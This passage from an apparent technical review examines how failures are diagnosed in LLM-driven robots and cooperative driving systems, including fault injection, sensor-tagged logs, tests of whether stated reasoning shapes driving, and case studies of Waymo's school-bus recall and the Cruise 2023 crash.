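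The labels are still more informative than the type of task. One task tests physical reactions by having the robot press whichever button lights up, but only eight of G0.5's 190 failures there came from the press or its timing. Another 90 came from misreading the light, and 88 from failing to respond when it changed. A failure can also lie between planning and movement. In 271 of 300 runs of the cooking task, InternW0 switched on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. It switched the heat on correctly but did not check that the previous step was complete.

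### Injecting faults into a robot arm

Investigators can avoid having to infer a failure's cause by planting the fault themselves, as the researchers did with RehabTeam. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) injected physical and software faults into a simulated robot arm that moves a red block to a marked zone.

Joy ran each episode twice, with the same starting state and fault settings. Llama 3, an open language model, planned one run, and a scripted planner that reads the block's position from the simulator and follows a standard routine planned the other. If both runs fail, the fault alone can explain the language model's failure, because a competent planner failed under it too.

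| Condition | Effect of the fault | Pairs | Scripted planner succeeded | Llama 3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor lag | The planner receives an old position for the block | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Grip slip | The gripper may lose the block as it lifts | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreachable target | The arm receives positions beyond its reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag and slip | Both faults at once | 5 | 2 | 2 |
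| Corrupted plan | Software deletes or garbles parts of the written plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the 60 pairs without a corrupted plan, the two planners succeeded and failed in the same episodes. Joy concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under physical faults and that the gap between the planners comes entirely from the text interface.

The sample is too small for the first conclusion. Even if the 60 pairs were independent, finding no disagreement would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 5%. But many of the pairs were near-copies. The lag never exceeded half a second, so its three supposed strengths were the same fault, and the unreachable target produced the same placement error in all five repeats of each setting. Counting each of the 11 combinations of fault and strength once raises that upper limit to about 24%.

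The main problem is that the task gave the planners little opportunity to differ, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't fix that. The lag was too mild to make either planner fail, and the unreachable target made success impossible for both. Shared random seeds determined when the block slipped. Any planner that could write the standard sequence of approach, grip, lift, move and release would have produced the same results. The study shows that Llama 3 could write that sequence, but not how the model reasons when a fault requires a new plan.

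Under physical faults, the two planners had the same success results but differed in other measures. With the unreachable-target fault at medium strength, Llama 3's run left the block 32 cm from the centre of the zone, compared with 22 cm for the scripted planner. The safety monitor recorded incidents with Llama 3 at all three strengths but with the scripted planner only at the highest.

The score of 15 to 0 for corrupted plans has a different weakness. It compares a system that has a fault with one that doesn't, because the scripted planner never writes its plan as text and so the fault never reached it. Joy acknowledges this and treats the result as a test of the interface. The paper's formula also implies that the software should have corrupted only 46% of plans at the lowest strength and 73% at the middle one, yet all ten Llama 3 runs at those strengths failed because the software rejected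 the plan. If the formula were right and only corrupted plans were rejected, all ten runs would fail this way about 0.4% of the time. The paper's slip probabilities of 27%, 52.5% and 86.5% also differ from the 38%, 66% and 95% that its formula gives.

Fault injection provides a known correct answer only if the fault occurred as described, so researchers need to log each injection as well as plan it. The paired design could still test the diagnostic methods in this section by showing whether a judge blames the planner for a slip that would have made any planner fail.

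### Checking a diagnosis against the sensors

Outside such experiments, an investigator has to test a proposed cause against whatever the robot measured. REFLECT, an early method published in 2023, turned a robot's sensor data into layered summaries that a language model used to explain a failure and plan a correction. But a wrong inference in a summary may appear as fact in the explanation.

*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this kind of mistake spread from one task to another. Qwen3.8-27B was writing and revising programs for a simulated robot and saving lessons for later tasks. One program closed the gripper on empty air in front of a drawer handle. The software reported that the gripper had closed, the drawer didn't open, and the model concluded that something was mechanically blocking the drawer. The system then gave up on a second task with the same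 drawer because of this conclusion. The "pick succeeded" entry in the warehouse log may likewise show only that the gripper finished closing.

Skeptic gives the model a log in which each entry is tagged as a reading from the robot, an observation from a depth camera, or an inference. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the jaws closed to 4.0 mm, the camera found no surface between the finger pads, and the nearest surface was 2.6 cm further ahead. The log recorded an empty grasp as an inference from these measurements. The log doesn't override the model's explanation, but the model can compare its explanation with the log and see which measurements support the inference.

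Sun and colleagues also tightened the rule for saving lessons. A proposed lesson enters the shared library only if the program behind it succeeded in at least 8 of 15 development runs and a fresh copy of the model could reproduce the repair from its description.

With both changes, the average number of tasks that the model wrongly declared impossible fell from 19.5 to 8.5 out of 60. Success rose from 63.4% to 78.3% on 80 simulated tasks, and from 35.3% to 47.0% on seven tasks in another simulator. The 80-task results average only two complete rounds of learning for each method. On the 60 tasks with a separate breakdown, the older method scored 63.6% and 76.6% in its two rounds, while Skeptic scored 89.2% and 84.5%, so both Skeptic rounds beat both of the older method's rounds. These totals don't show how much of the gain came from the log and how much from the stricter library.

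Removing a false diagnosis rarely led to a repair. On seven tasks that Qwen3.8-27B had failed every time, Sun and colleagues rewrote or deleted the model's claims that the task was impossible and required it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in 9 of 350 episodes. When they gave it strategies prepared by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342. Qwen could carry out a good repair but rarely found one itself, partly because it kept making small changes to an approach that didn't work.

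The log is also limited by what the sensors can detect. In the warehouse, a similar log could show that Robot A's gripper had closed on a box rather than on air, but not that the gripper's pads were worn.

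## Cars that negotiate in natural language

Two cars heading for the same stretch of motorway at 90 km/h have only seconds to agree which goes first, whereas two robots at a doorway can stop to work it out. Each car must then steer and brake as agreed. In *CoLMDriver*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use LLMs to settle such conflicts in ordinary language. They describe their system as the first of its kind to cover every stage from sensor data to control signals. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a successor, *CoLMIN*. Both teams report results from simulation only.

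### From a message to the brakes

In CoLMDriver, a vision-language model in each car reads the front camera image and a text list of nearby objects. It outputs an intention, which consists of a direction, such as "left lane change", and one of four speed commands: STOP, SLOWER, KEEP or FASTER. The cars also broadcast their planned paths. If two paths come too close, the cars involved form a group and negotiate in rounds:

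1. The cars take turns sending a message of at most 18 words about what they will do and what they want the others to do.
2. A critic, which runs on one of the cars, uses an LLM to convert the conversation into one speed command per car.
3. Each car's planner turns its command into waypoints, the positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds.
4. The critic scores the result. An LLM judges whether the cars agree, and a formula rates safety and efficiency from the waypoints.
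5. If a score is too low, the critic's comments go into the next round's prompts, and the cars revise their proposals.

Once the critic finds agreement, two controllers convert the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking. This lower layer runs continuously, so a car stays under control during a slow negotiation.

The conversion in step 2 can hide a fault. Its prompt defines SLOWER as a decrease in speed but also says that a car that yields "should stop". A message such as "I will slow down to let you in" could therefore become a command to slow or a command to stop. The two lead to very different paths, and the conversation alone doesn't show which one the planner received.

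CoLMIN keeps the lower layer but has the cars propose several plans in each round. Its critic combines the three scores into a total:

$$S = 0.5\,S_{\text{safety}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{consensus}}.$$

A plan passes if it scores at least 0.85. If no plan passes within three rounds, the cars use the best one. Two further modules give feedback. One comments on low-scoring plans, and the other checks longer negotiations for cars that keep repeating a rejected proposal.

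Because the total is a weighted sum, a high consensus score can make up for a lower safety score. A plan with full marks for efficiency and consensus passes with 0.7 for safety. The cars may also drive on a plan that never passed. Even with full marks for safety and consensus, a plan needs 0.25 for efficiency, and the final plans averaged 0.198. If the required and average efficiency scores use the same scale, at least a fifth of the final plans failed. An investigator would need to know whether a plan passed or was just the best available.

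### Driving results

Both teams used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a test set called InterDrive that Liu, Liu and colleagues created. InterDrive has 46 routes in ten kinds of scenario. Of these routes, 18 cross intersections, 20 merge and 8 change lanes. Between two and eight cars have conflicting routes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions, and a run succeeds only with a perfect score. A harder version adds 50 vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 50 cyclists.

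| System | Driving score | Success | Intersections | Merging | Lane changes | Success with added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic rules | 78.4 | 72% | 72% | 90% | 25% | 57% |
| CoLMDriver | 88.5 | 80% | 72% | 92% | 50% | 63% |
| CoLMIN | 90.1 | 81% | 78% | 90% | 63% | 67% |

CoLMDriver's totals don't match its results by scenario. Averaging the three scenario groups, weighted by number of routes, gives a driving score of 85.1 and a success rate of 77%. The same calculation reproduces the total driving scores of the fixed rules and CoLMIN. CoLMDriver may therefore lead the fixed rules by closer to 7 points than 10, and trail CoLMIN by closer to 5 points than 1.6.

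CoLMDriver's success rate fell to 13% when Liu, Liu and colleagues removed negotiation, which suggests that coordination matters a great deal in these scenarios. But the fixed rules provide most of the same benefit without using a language model to negotiate. At intersections with added traffic, the rules succeeded in 50% of runs and CoLMDriver in 44%.

Huang, Fan and colleagues credit a gain of 7 points to proposing several plans instead of one. But all four of their figures for the version with several plans match, after rounding, those the CoLMDriver paper gives for a version with single plans and no critic. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that proposing several plans helps.

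CoLMIN remains weakest at lane changes, failing on three of the eight routes. Its paper also describes individual failures. In one, a car completed its route but hit another vehicle, and in another, a car ran out of time after 4% of its route. These descriptions amount to detection, because they don't establish whether the negotiation, the waypoints or the controller caused the failure.

The negotiations are also slow. In CoLMIN they took 9.5 seconds on average, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 240 m. When the simulator counted the models' computing time in the merging scenarios, CoLMIN's driving score fell by about 3% and CoLMDriver's by 6.6%, so the lower layer handles the delay fairly well. The test doesn't cover delays in the radio link.

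### A late message at a merge

In this invented example, Car A is on a motorway and Car B is on the slip road that joins it. Each car is 4.5 m long. They agree far faster than the cars in CoLMIN's tests, but A's message takes 900 milliseconds to arrive instead of the usual 100, and B brakes only half as hard as its waypoints require.

| Milliseconds | Car | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Level with each other, 75 m from the merge point, at 25 m/s |
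| 200 | B | Offers to join either ahead of A or behind it |
| 500 | A | Replies that it will keep its speed and asks B to join behind |
| 1,400 | B | Receives A's reply |
| 1,450 | B | Agrees to slow down and join behind |
| 1,500 | B | Waypoints call for braking at 6 m/s²; the car slows at 3 m/s² |
| 3,000 | Both | Collide at the merge point |

After 1.5 seconds of braking, B has fallen back by

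$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 1.5^2 \approx 3.4 \text{ m},$$

so its front is still alongside A. Full braking would have put it 6.8 m back, clear of A. If the message had taken 100 milliseconds, B would have started braking at 700 milliseconds, and even its weak braking would have put it 7.9 m back. Either repair would have prevented the collision, so the failure has joint causes, as in the household examples.

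Someone reading only the conversation would find nothing wrong, since A made a request and B agreed. Several other explanations are possible until further records rule them out.

| Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The radio link delayed A's message | Times of sending and receipt, on synchronised clocks |
| A's computer held the message back | Time the model finished the text and time the radio transmitted it |
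| B received a damaged or incomplete message | The text as sent and as received |
| One car misjudged the other's position | Each car's view of the scene when it replied |
| The critic chose the wrong speed command | The command that B's planner received, and the resulting waypoints |
| The planner asked for more braking than the road allowed | Waypoints, brake pressure and wheel slip |
| B's controller or brakes were too weak | Waypoints, brake pressure and the motion achieved |

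A message can be late even if all the software works properly. In *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sarlak, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a radio link on which a car repeats each transmission until it gets through. If the link loses half of all transmissions, a message needs two attempts on average, and some may need many more. A developer could reduce the delay with a better link, or have each car ignore messages older than a set limit and fall back on a cautious default.

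When two cars collide, their motion sensors register the impact at the same moment, so an investigator can compare the two recorded times and correct for any difference between the clocks. A near miss provides no such shared event, so the cars must synchronise their clocks beforehand.

The failures in the last two rows of the table are diagnosed with the same measurements but would need different repairs. If the brake pressure was low, the controller never commanded full braking. If it was high and the wheels were slipping, the planner had assumed more grip than the wet road provided. High pressure without slip would suggest worn brakes.

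### Replaying the merge

In a simulator, an investigator can test these explanations by counterfactual replay, restoring the state at 500 milliseconds and running the episode again with A's message delivered on time. A second replay keeps the delay but gives B full braking, and a third makes both changes. If nothing else changed, the distance between the cars at the merge point would be as follows.

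| | B brakes at 3 m/s² | B brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Message takes 900 ms | Collision | About 2 m |
| Message takes 100 ms | About 3 m | About 11 m |

In practice other things would change, because an LLM writes each message in response to the earlier ones. In simplified form, car $i$'s message in round $K$ of a CoLMDriver negotiation is

$$m_i^K = \mathrm{LLM}_i\bigl(I_1, \ldots, I_n,\; M,\; c^{K-1}\bigr),$$

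where $I_1, \ldots, I_n$ are the speeds, positions and intentions of all $n$ cars, $M$ is the conversation so far, and $c^{K-1}$ is the critic's comment on the previous round. A change to one message therefore changes the input to every later message from every car. If four cars negotiate for three rounds, they send 12 messages, and a change to the first can alter the other 11.

The cars' movements change too. If B brakes earlier, a car behind it on the slip road must also brake earlier. The cameras then record a different scene, the planners produce different waypoints, and other cars may join the negotiation.

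An investigator could instead hold the other messages and movements fixed, but the replay might then make no sense. B would receive A's request at 600 milliseconds and still not agree to it until 1,450. When every car can react, the replay measures the full effect of the delay, including any new conflict it creates, but doesn't isolate the effect of the one message.

LLM replies and traffic can vary between runs, so the investigator should first repeat the episode unchanged. If it ended in a collision in 40 of 50 unchanged runs but in only 5 of 50 runs in which the message arrives on time, that would be strong evidence that the delay mattered in the simulated episode.

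Recordings from real roads can't replace a simulator for this purpose. Huang, Fan and colleagues note that many driving datasets are open-loop, meaning that the tested system's decisions can't change what happens next. Sarlak and colleagues ran their LLM on such data, including recordings from real roads, so they could score its decisions but not see how other drivers would have responded. Some simulated tests have the same limitation. When Liu, Liu and colleagues tested CoLMDriver on an older benchmark, the surrounding cars sent their intentions but never changed their behaviour, so no message could make them yield.

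Neither the CoLMDriver paper nor the CoLMIN paper reports how often anyone can correctly identify the cause of a failure in these cars. Researchers could measure this through fault injection, by delaying chosen messages or weakening one car's brakes in InterDrive, then running a diagnostic method on the logs without giving it any information about the faults. They would also need replays to check that each injected fault caused the failure, and normal runs to count false alarms. InterDrive has only four highway-merge routes, so they would have to create many variants.

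### Does readable negotiation make diagnosis easier?

The main advantage of negotiating in words is that a person can read what each car intended to do. If two cars both offer to yield and then stand still, or both insist on going first and collide, the person can see the conflict in their conversation. Hu and colleagues agree that language makes intentions easier to inspect.

CoLMIN already uses its conversations for a limited kind of diagnosis, in which one module checks for cars that stick to a rejected plan. Adding this module without changing the language model's size raised the driving score on lane changes from 62.3 to 66.0. This is weak evidence because there are only eight lane-change routes. Avoiding one collision like the paper's example, in which the car scored 60 instead of 100, would raise the average by 5 points.

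The main objection is that a stated reason may not have determined the action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, using four models that each drive a single car and write out their reasoning before they produce a path. The researchers changed the meaning of the reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", without changing the images. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the shift caused by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

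The largest average effect, in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, was 19.5% of the camera effect. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly linked, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 m, more than half the width of a typical motorway lane. The reasoning therefore did influence this model, though much less than the images did.

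The researchers also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may come from the measure, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading, and the Alpamayo examples in the paper are small nudges.

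Another model, AutoVLA, went in its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, yet most changes to the meaning of its reasoning barely moved its path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, offers a possible explanation for results like this. It notes that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. An investigator could use such text to predict what the car would do, but correcting the text might not change the driving.

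In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence for the same objection. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions about cause and effect and accuracy in predicting a path (r = −0.1). This shows that a model can be good at one and bad at the other, but not that any particular model ignores its own reasoning. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change. That test used only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' results over several hundred scenes are stronger evidence.

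Some developers try to enforce the link between words and actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists methods that reward a model in training when its reasoning and path agree, and monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the car is driving. Such a monitor has to translate between two formats, because the reasoning often refers to things in the scene, whereas the path is a list of coordinates (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026). Even when the two match, the monitor can't show that the reasoning caused the path, as AutoVLA's results demonstrate.

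The link is probably stronger in CoLMDriver, because its planner receives the agreed speed command. But the planner also uses sensor data, so an investigator must still compare the command with the waypoints. The link between a stated reason and the command is less certain, and neither negotiation paper tests it. At the merge, B's promise to slow down would be useful evidence of what it was trying to do. If B had added that it was slowing because of a lorry behind A, an investigator would have to replay the episode without the lorry to check this.

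## Waymo and stopped school buses: a repair whose effect is in doubt

After its robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, found a software fault and repaired it in November 2025, but more incidents followed. Two US federal agencies are investigating. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes.

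As far as is publicly known, a Waymo car has one automated driving system, not a team of LLM agents. The system can send questions to a remote assistance worker, who answers without driving the car. Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's questions to the company and the NTSB's preliminary account don't mention a language model. The software could still use one, but nothing in these documents suggests that several agents discuss what the car should do.

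### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, was extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 17 October. Its file contained only this incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

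Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The Austin school district counted 19 in the first months of the school year, including one in which a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

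Waymo gave its own account in a report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, its engineers found a fault while studying a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board decided to issue a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

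### What Waymo's diagnosis explained

Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of its software. The first, a long-standing part, kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The second predicted what other road users were about to do, and Waymo had changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to get out of the way.

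The new software therefore prioritizes staying still for a school bus with active signals over clearing the way. As Waymo describes it, the repair doesn't depend on better predictions. A car could still wrongly judge that it was blocking the bus, but it should now stay where it is.

Waymo provided much less detail about verification. It told NHTSA that it had validated the new software successfully, but the recall report doesn't describe the tests. The update also included other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a clear improvement afterwards would not show which change caused it.

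The diagnosis probably didn't cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin and Atlanta had recorded a combined 25 incidents, so at least 13 were not on Waymo's list. Some of those may not have led to a citation. But Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour first appeared with the August release. If Atlanta's earliest incident was in May, something else must have caused it.

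It is unclear whether the fault caused the incident that started the investigation. Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to the same day, 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. But NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. These could be two accounts of one event or two separate events.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

Eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the repair, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin after a person gave it a wrong answer. The bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student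 Passengers* (2026) gives the following sequence:

1. Three other vehicles overtook the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

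There was no crash. The NTSB called its account preliminary and had not determined the probable cause, but two days later a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The worker's answer was certainly wrong, but whether it was the cause, or the only cause, depends on the rest of the system.

| Part of the system | Contribution | Probable effect of correcting it |
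|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped, but referred the question of the signals to a person | With a correct and confident reading of the signals, it would not have needed to ask |
| Wording of the question | Asked two things at once: whether this was a school bus, and whether its signals were active | Would have helped if the worker misunderstood the question, but not if the worker misread the image |
| Worker | Answered "No" | A "Yes" would have kept the car where it was |
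| Operating rule | Apparently let the car leave after a single answer | A second check could have stopped the car despite the wrong answer |

The NTSB established that the car stopped, what question it sent the worker, what the worker replied, and that the car then drove on. The effects in the last column are inferences. The operating rule is also an inference, because the NTSB's account does not describe what the car's software had detected, what the worker could see, or what conditions the car had to meet before moving.

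The worker could have answered "No" for several reasons. They may have thought that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off, or they may have pressed the wrong button. Strobing lights can look dark in a single video frame, and four vehicles had just driven past, which may have suggested that the bus had finished loading. These explanations need different repairs, such as a clearer question, better video or more training. Splitting the question in two would let investigators see from the log which half the worker got wrong, even if it didn't prevent the error.

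Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the worker's answer, unless the car's uncertainty also counts as a mistake, in which case the car's error is decisive because it came first. But stopping to ask was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and many engineers would call it good design. The methods for joint causes don't single out one cause either. If correcting any one of the car's uncertainty, the wrong answer and the permissive rule would have prevented the violation, each would receive a Shapley share of one third.

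Changing the rule looks like the most useful repair, because it could catch wrong answers whatever their cause. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. It could also keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm. The camera check would fail if the cameras had missed the arm, and the car's request for help suggests that its software was uncertain about something. Either rule would also delay the car when the stopped vehicle wasn't a school bus or had broken down with its signals on.

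The Waymo car acted on the worker's one-word answer, much as a car in CoLMDriver, an LLM team, acts on the critic's speed command. In both systems, an investigator needs to know what the worker or critic saw as well as what they sent.

Other parts of the diagnosis would be different with an LLM agent in the worker's place. Investigators can interview the worker, though a person's account of a decision has its own weaknesses. They could give an LLM agent the same image 50 times, each time as if it were new, to measure how often it answers "No", but they can't do this with a person. The Waymo case provides no evidence about how often LLM agents would make this mistake or how well automated methods would diagnose it.

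### Why did the incidents continue?

The January incident can be explained without the fault described in the recall. The car waited, requested help and moved only after it received a reply. The NTSB hasn't ruled out that the old fault contributed, but the published sequence of events suggests a different cause for the same type of violation.

The earliest claims that the repair had failed were premature. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin had recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. But Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars in those incidents may still have been running the old version.

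This can't explain the later incidents. Austin's total was 19 when NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November, under the title *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). By mid-January it was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case in Austin on 25 March.

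On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation that began in October 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", which was 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents, but it has not found that the repair failed.

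The majority is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the periods before and after the repair differ in length. Suppose that Waymo's cars illegally passed 10 buses in the two months before the repair and 15 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. The real totals aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on a reading of the filing, reports that NHTSA marked them as confidential.

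Even a monthly rate would be hard to interpret, because the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encounter changes. It rises as the fleet grows, and Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas in six months, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It falls during school holidays. A better measure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had.

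In response to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known case of the original fault didn't lead to one, and the period since March includes the summer holidays. Austin's records may also be incomplete. The city's dashboard showed two school-bus reports for 2026 by mid-May, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, but at least three incidents had been reported, on 12 and 14 January and 25 March.

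Still, if Waymo's statement is accurate, about seven months without a citation would be a real improvement, since Austin's total rose by five in about seven weeks over the previous winter. But the violations continued for months after the November 2025 repair, so the improvement would not show that the repair worked. A later change to the software or to remote assistance may have caused it.

Several explanations for the later incidents remain open, and different incidents may have different causes:

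- **The repair was incomplete.** The cars may still have given something else priority over staying still in situations that Waymo's tests did not include.
- **There was another software fault.** A car may have failed to recognise a bus or its signals. An older fault of this kind could also explain incidents before August 2025.
- **Remote assistance gave wrong answers.** The January incident shows that this can happen, but neither Waymo nor the agencies have published how many other incidents involved remote assistance.
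- **A later update caused a new fault.** The August 2025 release had done exactly that. Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working*, notes that Waymo was also reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively. The timing is suggestive, but there is no direct evidence of a link.

The records that NHTSA requested in December 2025 could distinguish many of these cases. For each incident, it asked for the software version and for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, shown alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do. If the car predicted that the bus was about to move, the original fault would be a likely cause. If the software never registered the stop arm, the problem would be in perception.

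NHTSA also asked for video of any remote assistance and for the criteria that allowed the software or a remote worker to send a car past a stopped school bus. It made these requests almost six weeks before the worker in Michigan answered "No". If Waymo had examined those criteria in its original diagnosis, it might have found the weakness before January.

### Decisions made with an incomplete diagnosis

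Waymo's diagnosis determined both the repair and which vehicles the recall covered. Waymo counted cars that had run software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release. A fault in remote assistance would not be tied to those dates and might require changes to staff procedures as well as to the cars. If NHTSA finds through its query that the repair was inadequate, it could press for a new or wider recall.

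Waymo kept its cars running in Austin while the cause of the later incidents was unknown. The school district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Wilkins reports that Austin school police chief Wayne Sneed told CNN that Waymo declined and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

In Waymo's defence, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, and he cited their low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. Human drivers set a low standard here, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But Peña's statement included no rates for passing school buses. Waymo was already making the claim by 5 December, less than three weeks after it finished installing the update. It may have had good simulation results, but it had little experience with the repaired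 cars on real roads, and those weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday.

A company can restrict a service before it knows why a failure happened, as Waymo did twice in 2026. After a car drove into floodwater on 20 April, Waymo restricted driving that same day where fast roads were likely to flood, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). After several cars entered motorway construction zones, the company restricted motorway driving "until the root causes could be identified" and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

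The same reasoning could have justified a restriction around school buses, especially after January. The main argument against Austin's proposal is that it would have closed the service for more than eight hours on every school day. Keeping cars away from schools would have disrupted the service less, but it would not have covered buses that pick up children elsewhere. A more precise option was to stop remote workers from sending any car past a possible school bus until Waymo understood the January error. This would have delayed some trips and left most unaffected. It would not have prevented violations that occurred without remote assistance, so its value depends on how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

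The investigations may take much longer than the decisions they are meant to inform. Safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB to need 12 to 24 months for its final report, so the report may not appear until early 2028. Waymo says it will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Waymo regularly updates its cars' software, so it had probably replaced the version it installed as the repair in November 2025 before the query opened. Testing today's cars could show whether they stop for school buses now, but not whether that repair worked. To determine whether it did, NHTSA would need to test the old version or match each incident to the software the car was running at the time.

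## Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023: an incomplete account and a suspended permit

To judge Waymo's repair, NHTSA needs records that only Waymo holds. Three years earlier, California officials said that Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had shown them only part of such a record. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

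Cruise's car used separate software components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. These components were not a team of language-model agents, but an error in one could still cause an error in the next.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. It also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which acted for both Cruise and GM, to examine what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services.

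### From the first impact to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. In this timeline from Exponent's analysis, time zero is when the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
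|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
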